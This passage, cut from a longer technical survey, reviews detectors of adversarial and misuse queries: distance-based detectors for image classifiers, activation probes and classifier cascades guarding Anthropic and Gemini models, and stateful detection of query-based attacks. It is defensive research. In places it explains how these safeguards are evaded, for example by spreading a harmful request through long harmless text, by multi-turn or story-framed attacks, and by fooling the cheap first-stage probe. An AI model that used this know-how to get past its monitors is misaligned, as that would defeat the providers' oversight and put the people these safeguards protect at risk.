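| (6, 4), stored | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (4, 6), stored | (−1, 1) | 1.41 | 2 |
| (7, 3), new query | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 8 |

If the provider accepts any query no farther from the mean than its farthest stored dog, it accepts this query using Euclidean distance, because 2.83 is less than 4.24, but rejects it using Mahalanobis distance, because 8 is greater than 2. The Mahalanobis distance is large because the two activations rise and fall together in the stored dogs, while in the query one is high and the other is low.

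Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector that reads several layers:

1. Run the training images through the target model. At the end of each main block of layers, average each channel over the image to get a short vector.
2. For each of these layers, calculate the mean vector of every class and a single covariance matrix that all classes share.
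3. When a query arrives, find the closest class at each layer.
4. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that brings the query closer to that class, and measure the distance again. This shift made ordinary and unusual images easier to tell apart.
5. Add up the distances from all layers, with a weight for each layer that a logistic regression has learned.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance with a known result. If the activations of every class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax layer computes. A softmax classifier's activations may still follow some other distribution. But when Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the closest mean, this was about as accurate as the classifier itself.

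Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes also provides more data to estimate it. For a layer with 512 activations, the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class, which is too few to estimate an invertible matrix for each class separately. The shared matrix is estimated from all 50,000 training images.

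### Checking the neighbours' labels at every layer

If a classifier labels an image of a dog "cat", some layer must have moved the image's activations from near those of dogs to near those of cats. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for this change. At each layer, it finds the *k* training images whose activations are closest to the query's by cosine distance. The nonconformity of each possible label is the number of these neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label.

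Suppose a three-layer classifier labels a query "cat" and *k* = 5. The neighbours are four dogs and one cat at the first layer, three dogs and two cats at the second, and five cats at the third. The nonconformity is 4 + 3 + 0 = 7 for "cat" and 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 for "dog".

To judge whether 7 is high, the provider needs a calibration set of benign images not used for training. Suppose ten such images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7 for their true labels. One of the ten reaches 7, so "cat" gets a value of 0.1, and "dog" gets 0 because none reaches 8. The query's credibility is the highest value over all labels, here 0.1. An ordinary cat with a single dog among its neighbours would have a credibility of 0.7.

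Credibility's practical advantage over the other scores is that it comes with a limit on false positives. If benign queries resemble the calibration images, flagging those with a credibility below 0.05 should flag at most about 5% of them. For two of their three datasets, Papernot and McDaniel set *k* to 75 and used 750 calibration images, so credibility changed in steps of 0.13 percentage points. A provider that wanted a lower FPR per query would need a larger calibration set. It would also have to store every training image's activations at every layer, and each early layer had tens of thousands of activations per image.

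### What the four papers measured

Papernot and McDaniel mainly report how often the neighbours recovered an adversarial image's original label. On MNIST digits altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, their method gave the right label 94.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the unprotected classifier. On BIM images, it was right 16.8% of the time. These figures are not detection rates, since a detector only has to notice the attack. Papernot and McDaniel also show that most adversarial images made from a set of traffic-sign photographs had a credibility below 0.5, but a threshold that high could flag up to half of all honest queries. They give no true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

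The other three papers report AUROCs. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for detectors trained with examples of the same attack used to test them.

| Score | Measured by | Target model | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | Ma and colleagues | 12 layers | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Density and uncertainty | Feinman and colleagues | 12 layers | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
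| LID | Ma and colleagues | 12 layers | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LID | Lee and colleagues | ResNet, 34 layers | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues | ResNet, 34 layers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The BIM results in the top three rows are for the version that continues after the label flips. Against the version that stops as soon as the label flips, the AUROC was 0.68 for density alone and 0.83 for LID. On the other datasets, Feinman and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.93 for MNIST and 0.90 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, LID had an AUROC of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.98 on SVHN.

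In the two LID rows, Ma and colleagues found the Carlini-Wagner attack much easier to detect than FGSM, and Lee and colleagues found the opposite. The target model and the attack settings evidently matter as much as the choice of score, so a provider can't rely on a published AUROC for its own model.

In Lee and colleagues' own tests, Mahalanobis distance beat LID in most cases. It did less well against DeepFool, with an AUROC of 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100 for the ResNet. Wójcik and colleagues later tested it against PGD, which Lee and colleagues had not included, and measured an AUROC of 0.90 on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues' introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner images caught at an FPR of 5%, but their results table shows that it is the AUROC.

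None of these figures is for transferred images, which are adversarial examples made on a different model. Lu, Chen and Yu tested LID on such images using MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it ineffective (*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2018).

Mahalanobis distance is still a common baseline. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, compares a new method with it on CIFAR-10. *AEGIS* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that both LID and Mahalanobis distance often perform worse on deeper networks and complex datasets. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) proposes a newer detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This detector did worse than the 2018 version on CIFAR-100 against DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, probably because its covariance estimates were unstable with so many dimensions and classes.

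*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on radiology images and found it less accurate than the paper's own method on all three classifiers, with more false positives. For one classifier, a vision transformer, the test used a single layer because using more would have taken too much computation. This may have hurt Mahalanobis distance's results, since combining layers improved them considerably in Lee and colleagues' experiments. On language-model traffic, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reported a false-positive rate of 14.2% per traffic window for a Mahalanobis baseline and 0.3% for its own method.

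### Which scores need attack examples

Feinman and colleagues call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the density and the uncertainty taken separately. However, they trained the logistic regression that combines the two on all four types of attack in the test.

| Score | What the provider stores | What the attack examples set |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Penultimate-layer activations of the training images | Nothing for density alone, or the weights if it is combined with uncertainty |
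| LID | Activations of benign images at every layer | The number of neighbours and the layer weights |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and a covariance matrix for each layer | The layer weights and the size of the pixel shift |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbours | Activations and labels of the training images at every layer, and the calibration scores | Nothing |

A provider can compute Mahalanobis distance at a single layer without any attack examples. But it needs examples of attacks, or of some other kind of abnormal input, to decide how much weight to give each layer. Wójcik and colleagues note that Lee and colleagues offer no fully unsupervised version of their detector.

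To test whether the detector could catch attacks it wasn't tuned on, Lee and colleagues tuned it on FGSM images alone. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance barely fell for BIM (to 0.99) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (from 0.96 to 0.94), but it fell from 0.92 to 0.78 for DeepFool. On SVHN, the DeepFool score fell from 0.96 to 0.72. One possible reason is that the layers where FGSM is easiest to detect are not the best ones for detecting DeepFool.

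LID gave mixed results in the same kind of test. Ma and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.93 against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 when trained on single-step gradient images, compared with 0.99 when trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack itself. But Lee and colleagues found that LID's AUROC against BIM on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.97 to 0.56 when they tuned the detector on FGSM.

Tuning on the wrong attack can even reverse a detector's ranking. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the single-step images using only dropout uncertainty. Its AUROC against the longer BIM attack was 0.03, so it nearly always ranked a BIM image as less suspicious than a benign one. The detector had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but BIM had pushed its images so far past the class boundary that the model's uncertainty about them was unusually low.

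These tests suggest that tuning on one simple attack often helps to detect others, but a provider can't tell in advance which ones. Removing attack examples altogether can weaken detection much more. For the layer-wise autoencoders, it cut the AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet from 0.98 to 0.68.

### Unusual queries that are not attacks

An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data. Suppose a customer mistakenly sends a photograph of a house number to a company's classifier for animals and vehicles. The photograph's activations may lie far from those of every class, even though the customer isn't attacking the classifier.

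Lee and colleagues use one score to detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, which they present as a strength. For a provider that wants to identify attackers, however, the score also produces false positives when honest customers send out-of-distribution images. Lee and colleagues set the threshold for their CIFAR-10 ResNet so that the detector flagged 5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. After tuning on FGSM images, with no out-of-distribution examples, the detector flagged 76% of the SVHN house numbers at that threshold and 96% of the images from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

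Credibility is also low for unusual queries that aren't adversarial. When Papernot and McDaniel rotated handwritten digits by 45 degrees, as might happen with a crooked scan, mean credibility was 9%. It was 6% for printed letters, which their digit classifier was not trained on. The limit on false positives no longer holds for such queries because they don't resemble the calibration images.

Feinman et al. and Ma et al. partly addressed the confusion by counting images with random noise as benign when training and testing their detectors. This teaches a detector not to flag one type of benign but unusual input. It doesn't cover rotated images, images from new cameras or subjects outside the training classes, and it would be hard to collect examples of everything customers might send.

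Even a small share of unusual traffic can produce far more false alarms than true detections. Suppose 10,000 queries include 10 adversarial examples and 500 harmless but unusual images, and the detector flags 90% of both groups and 1% of the remaining 9,490 queries. It flags 9 attacks, 450 unusual images and about 95 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged queries are attacks. A high score would be a reasonable basis for warning the customer that the model's answer may be wrong, but on its own it is weak evidence that the customer is an attacker.

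*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies images altered so heavily that other classifiers no longer recognize them, although the target model still gives them their original label. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance flagged 100% of these images, a higher rate than for genuine out-of-distribution data, while two scores based on the model's outputs flagged almost none. But when the attack was modified to evade the detector by adding a small penalty for Mahalanobis distance, the detection rate fell to zero.

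## Probes on the activations of language models

The provider of a language model can train a probe on the model's activations to detect requests for forbidden output. Detectors for image classifiers used the same idea, but probes appeal to language-model providers mainly because they take little compute to run. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described probes they had developed for their commercial models. Both companies got their best results by combining a probe with a larger classifier that checks only part of the traffic.

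### Why providers returned to activations

A second language model can screen a chat model's traffic by reading every exchange, but this is expensive. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of filtering prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds about 25% to the running cost. A filter as capable as the target model could double the cost.

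A probe avoids most of this computation because the target model has to compute its activations anyway to produce an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation needed per token (a word or part of a word). If the target model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

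A separate classifier also has to be much smaller than the target model to limit the extra computation. A probe can use the target model's representations, which may capture the meaning of a disguised request better than a small model's would.

### Scoring a token and then a whole text

Each layer outputs a vector of activations for every token. The model processes text from left to right, so this vector can reflect the token itself and everything before it. If **h**<sub>t</sub> is the vector for token *t*, a linear probe estimates the probability that the text is harmful as

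*p*<sub>t</sub> = σ(**w** · **h**<sub>t</sub> + *b*)

where **w** contains one learned weight per activation, *b* is a learned constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number into a probability. The number inside the brackets is called the logit. With **w** = (0.5, −1, 2), *b* = −1 and activations (2, 1, 1.5), the logit is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2 and the probability is 0.88. To use several layers, the provider joins their vectors into one longer vector.

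The provider then has to combine the token scores into a score for the whole text. Taking the mean uses every token, while taking the maximum uses only the most suspicious one. There are several compromises:

- An exponential moving average (EMA) mixes each new score with the running average, EMA<sub>t</sub> = α*z*<sub>t</sub> + (1 − α)EMA<sub>t−1</sub>. The probe's output is the highest value that the average reaches.
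- A rolling mean averages the scores in every window of, say, 10 consecutive tokens. The output is the highest of these averages.
- An attention probe takes a weighted mean of the scores. It learns a second vector **q** and gives token *t* a weight proportional to exp(**q** · **h**<sub>t</sub>), so that relevant tokens count for more.

Suppose ordinary tokens have a logit of −3 and harmful-looking tokens have a logit of 4. Suppose also that the attention probe gives a harmful-looking token e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of an ordinary one. The short attack below has 20 tokens and the long attack has 1,000, and each contains 10 consecutive harmful-looking tokens. The harmless text also has 1,000 tokens, one of which looks harmful by chance.

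| Method of combining | Short attack | Long attack | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 3.7 | −1.8 | −2.9 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest EMA (α = 0.5) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | −2.3 |

With a threshold of 0, the mean and the attention-weighted mean catch the short attack but miss the long one, because its ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones. The maximum catches both attacks but also flags the harmless text. The EMA would need a higher threshold, such as 2, to avoid flagging the harmless text. The rolling mean classifies all three texts correctly.

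### Probes compared with separate classifiers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family. They trained each detector on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. Half of them sought information about building bioweapons, and the data included jailbreak templates, ciphers and various languages. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from red-teamers, people a company invites to attack its system and find weaknesses. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded dangerous.

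Their mean probe averaged the activations over all tokens. They trained the EMA probe the same way, but in use it scored tokens one at a time, with α = 0.5. For a suffix probe, they added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the final token. They also retrained a copy of the target model's last layer as a classifier and kept the original layer to produce answers.

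| Detector | Cost, as a share of the target model's | Comparison with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | About equal to the one costing 25% |

The compute figures for the mean probe, the EMA probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true values depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues ranked performance by the area under the ROC curve for FPRs between 0.1% and 10% per prompt. They put the FPR on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. They considered the TPR at any single FPR too noisy for comparing detectors.

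Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement. On data like their training data, the retrained layers had a much higher error than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representations generalize better to unfamiliar attacks. If so, a provider that chose a detector by its error on familiar data would pick the wrong one.

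The red-teamers in this study had attacked other models and knew nothing about the probes, so the results don't show how well a probe withstands attacks aimed at it. Small classifiers may also be capable of more than this comparison suggests, because more training data would probably improve them.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished reply

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers (2025) were separate language models trained on synthetic data that followed a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content. One checked the prompt and another the reply. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful request through harmless text or by having the model reply in coded language. To make this harder, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built exchange classifiers, which evaluate the prompt and reply together while the target model is still generating the reply.

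Training a probe for this task is difficult because the label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give harmful instructions. If every token counts equally in training, the probe has to fit both labels to the same opening, and it fits them best by assigning that harmless text a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores. The loss for one exchange, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

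*L* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *w*<sub>t</sub> · BCE(*y*, σ(*z*<sub>t</sub>)), with *w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(*z*<sub>s</sub>/τ)

where *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, *z*<sub>t</sub> is the logit at token *t* after smoothing, and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.

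With τ = 1, the value that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used, logits of −3, −3, 2 and 4 get weights of 0.001, 0.001, 0.119 and 0.879. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.04, because the low scores at the start get little weight. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.79, because the high scores at the end are false alarms and get most of the weight. With equal weights, the loss would be 1.56 in both cases. The heavy penalty for false alarms suits a system in which a single flag stops the rest of the reply.

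The smoothing replaces each token's logit with the mean over the last 16 tokens, so that one stray token cannot trigger a flag. In use, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces this mean because it requires storing only one number between tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the weighting and the smoothing each reduced missed attacks, and that using them together worked best. Much longer windows made the probe worse.

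A probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers missed more. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so a false-positive rate measured on general conversation may be an underestimate for a provider with many scientists among its customers.

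Averaging the probe's logit with that of the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their rankings of the most suspicious exchanges differed more than those of two separate classifiers did, so one could more often correct the other's mistakes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for the average on the test data, which may explain part of the gain, but they report that equal weights worked nearly as well.

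### The cascade on production traffic

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to an expensive one. The first stage can afford many false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works as follows:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its reply.
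2. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system computes a final logit as 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's.
4. If this final score is too high, the system refuses the request.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Since very little traffic is harmful, the false-positive rate per query is probably close to 0.05% and cannot be much higher.

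In a separate test of the system, red-teamers received eight questions about weapons and tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got an answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The table compares the four systems they tested, with the cost of the older design set to 100.

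| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe-first cascade uses by far the least compute, adding about 1% according to Anthropic. That is consistent with the table, since the original 2025 system added 23%, and 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%. Its refusal rate is much lower than the original system's 0.38%, but two other designs in the table refused even fewer queries.

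The evidence that the probe-first cascade is also harder to attack is weaker. If red-teamers had found vulnerabilities in it at the same rate as in the cascade of two language models, they would have found 1.7 on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. The tests also used different target models, and the red-teamers attacking the two cascades had four new questions. Still, reducing the cost by a factor of eight didn't make the system obviously easier to attack. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

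### What a cascade costs

The average cost per query is

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* · *c*<sub>2</sub>

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 per query, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. A probe costs almost nothing, so passing on 5.5% of traffic to the same kind of second stage costs about 0.055 per query. This is about one-eighth as much, in line with the measured saving.

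By the same calculation, halving the share passed on from 10% to 5% would roughly halve the cost of a probe-first cascade. It would reduce the cost of the cascade of two language models by only 12%, because most of that cost is in the first stage.

A retrained layer is a more accurate first stage than a probe, but it uses more of the compute budget. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried both with a second stage as large as the target model. If the whole cascade may use at most 5% as much compute as the target model, a retrained layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough to check 0.75% of traffic in the second stage. An EMA probe uses 0.1%, which leaves enough to check 4.9%. The EMA probe was the best first stage on this budget, while the retrained layer generally did better with larger budgets. Either could cut compute by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance.

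The low-compute cascade was sometimes slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the probe in its first stage cleared some harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged. But attacks that the probe misses never reach the large classifier, so an attacker who learns to fool the probe can avoid the large classifier. If the probe catches 95% of attacks and the large classifier catches 98% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%.

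### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because legitimate security work involves similar questions, such as how a past breach happened. The researchers trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the training prompts were short, but a customer can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, such as the code of several software projects followed by a question.

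To test this case, they hid harmful requests at the start, near the end or at the end of very long prompts filled with public code. They also tested harmless long prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and prompts altered with known jailbreak methods. They chose thresholds to minimize a weighted error in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. All the rates below are per prompt or conversation.

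| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.2% |
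| Attention with rolling means | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack because a short harmful request barely changes an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The attention probe had the same problem, even though it gives relevant tokens more weight. In one passage, Kramár and colleagues write that it flags too many long prompts, but in their results it flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks.

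MultiMax, a new design, removes this dilution by using only the highest-scoring tokens. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a vector **y**<sub>t</sub>. The probe then has several "heads", each with its own learned vector **v**<sub>h</sub>, and its score is

*f* = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>t</sub> (**v**<sub>h</sub> · **y**<sub>t</sub>)

MultiMax sums each head's highest score in the prompt, so adding harmless text can't lower the total, but it can raise it because every extra token is another chance for a high score. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to trigger a flag, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false positive, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

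Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a compromise for further tests. This probe takes an attention-weighted mean within every window of 10 tokens and outputs the highest of these means. Harmless neighbours can pull down the score of a single suspicious token, although a token with a high enough weight can still trigger a flag alone. Without training on long prompts, the probe did nearly as well on them as an attention probe that was trained on them. Including long prompts raised the training cost by a factor of 22, because their activations don't fit in the memory of the machines that train the probe.

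The tests also revealed problems other than prompt length. The chosen probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so it would be unsuitable for blocking a security company's queries without a further check. Using a full language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would not have solved this, because it flagged 14.1% of the same questions.

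### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

The Gemini cascade has two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Prompts with scores in between go to a language model, which makes the final decision. The Gemini cascade can therefore flag a prompt based on the probe's score alone, whereas Anthropic's cascade requires a second check before any refusal.

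Kramár and colleagues claim that the cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, while sending less than 10% of prompts to that model. But they plot the weighted error, which also includes false positives, and the margins of error overlap. They also compared thresholds using the test results, which may make the cascade look better than it is. It is safer to conclude that the cascade is about as accurate as the language model and costs less than a tenth as much to run.

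The exact saving is unclear because Kramár and colleagues give different figures. They report that 8% of prompts are passed on to the language model in one place and about 3% in another. Since the probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much as the language model, these shares would put the total cost at about 1/12 or 1/33 of the cost of running the language model on every prompt, if all prompts cost the same. Elsewhere they put it at about 1/50.

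In their results, Gemini 2.5 Flash has a weighted error of 2.04%, lower than any probe's, although they also state that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested. The best probe trained without long prompts has a weighted error of 2.50%. The argument for using a probe is therefore that it is nearly as accurate as the language model and costs far less.

According to Kramár and colleagues, Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy cyber-misuse probes in Gemini products. The error rates above come from their test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes flag honest customers. Anthropic also protects its later model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, but those classifiers may not be activation probes.

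### Which layer to use, and what the probe learns there

Other hidden-state detectors from 2025 and 2026 were tested on public datasets instead of production traffic. Several of these tests suggest that early layers contain less information about harm than later ones. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained a linear probe on each layer with 3,600 prompts and tested it on 400. Accuracy was as low as 76% in the early layers and peaked at 93% in later ones.

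In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. It had mostly learned to recognize a prompt's topic or source. A middle-layer probe reached an AUROC of 0.933 on the harmful-versus-harmless task and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but an adaptive attack evaded it completely.

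The same problem can go unnoticed if the training and test prompts come from the same collections. The security company Zenity Labs found that an activation classifier did much worse on datasets left out of training than on held-out prompts from the training datasets. A provider should therefore keep whole datasets out of training, including harmless ones on dangerous-sounding topics, to check whether a probe has learned to recognize harm.

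Results can also vary considerably between datasets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small neural-network probes with 12.6 million parameters on the activations of the open-weight model LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probes' F1 score was 99% on one public benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. The paper describes these scores as competitive with those of separate guard models more than 1,000 times as large.

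The layer can also be chosen automatically. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) deals with instructions to robots, some of which sound harmless but would be dangerous to carry out. Its detector is a linear probe on a single layer. For each target model, the researchers choose the layer with the highest accuracy in five-fold cross-validation on the training data. The highest of many measured accuracies slightly overstates the probe's true accuracy, so a provider should measure the final error rate on new data.

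The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) converts each token's intermediate activations into a prediction of the next token and calculates the prediction's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when the prediction is certain and 2 bits when it is split evenly between four tokens. The detector then scores how entropy changes over the prompt. Its labels record only whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt, not whether the attempt would succeed.

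A provider can also use the probe's output to change how the model processes a prompt. The system in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) bypasses any layer whose activations indicate a jailbreak with a probability above 0.7. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts but disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless ones. This FPR of 6% is 120 times the share of queries that Anthropic's cascade flagged in production, although the two figures come from very different traffic.

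## Comparing each query with earlier ones to catch adversarial examples in the making

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones, so it can catch an adversarial example while the attacker is still building it. Chen and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in 2019 and believed their detector was the first of its kind. Later designs made the comparison faster and assessed whole groups of queries. The main difficulty is that honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as successive frames from a fixed camera.

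### Why the queries lie so close together

In a query-based attack, the attacker learns about the target model from small differences between its outputs. Chen and colleagues tested two such attacks: NES (natural evolution strategies), which estimates the gradient, and the Boundary Attack, which follows the boundary between two labels.

Suppose an attacker wants the model to label a dog photograph "cat", and the API returns only labels. NES starts from a photograph of a cat and gradually turns it into the dog photograph while keeping the label "cat". At each step, it adds random noise to the current image to get four test points. It then sends 50 slightly different copies of each test point and uses the share labelled "cat" as an estimate of the model's confidence in that label. If the model labels 30 of the 50 copies "cat" around one point and 45 around another, the estimates are 0.6 and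 0.9, so the attacker learns which direction makes the model more confident in "cat". Each step takes 4 × 50 = 200 queries.

By default, the copies of a test point differ from it by at most 0.001 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a quarter of one brightness level. For CIFAR-10 images, their Euclidean distance from the test point is about 0.03. Unrelated photographs are much farther apart. When Chen and colleagues compared raw pixels, a detector that flagged any image whose 50 nearest neighbours were less than 5.07 away on average flagged only 0.1% of benign images.

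The attacker can't simply spread the queries out, because the answers would then reflect the model's behaviour away from the test point. NES still worked fairly well with copies 64 times farther from that point, but that distance was only 2.3, less than half the threshold.

The Boundary Attack also starts from a cat photograph. It alternates between a small step towards the dog photograph and a random step sideways, and keeps only the steps that leave the label unchanged. The attack stopped working when Chen and colleagues made the steps large enough to avoid detection.

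Newer attacks need fewer queries but still keep them close together. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) report that HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), a faster successor to the Boundary Attack, uses 96% of its queries to estimate gradients. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that, for ImageNet photographs, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign images.

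### Stateful Detection

Chen and colleagues' method, Stateful Detection, stores each account's queries separately and scores a new query by its mean distance to the *k* nearest stored ones. An earlier detector, PRADA, also compared a client's queries with one another, but to catch model extraction.

The distances are between embeddings from a similarity encoder. To build the encoder, Chen and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers, and continued training with a contrastive loss:

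*L* = ‖*e*<sub>i</sub> − *e*<sub>p</sub>‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*<sub>j</sub> − *e*<sub>n</sub>‖²)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> and *e*<sub>p</sub> are the embeddings of an image and an altered copy of it, such as one that is slightly rotated, shifted, brighter or noisier, and *e*<sub>j</sub> and *e*<sub>n</sub> are those of two different images. Training reduces the loss, which pulls the embeddings of an image and its copy together and pushes those of different images at least a margin *m* apart.

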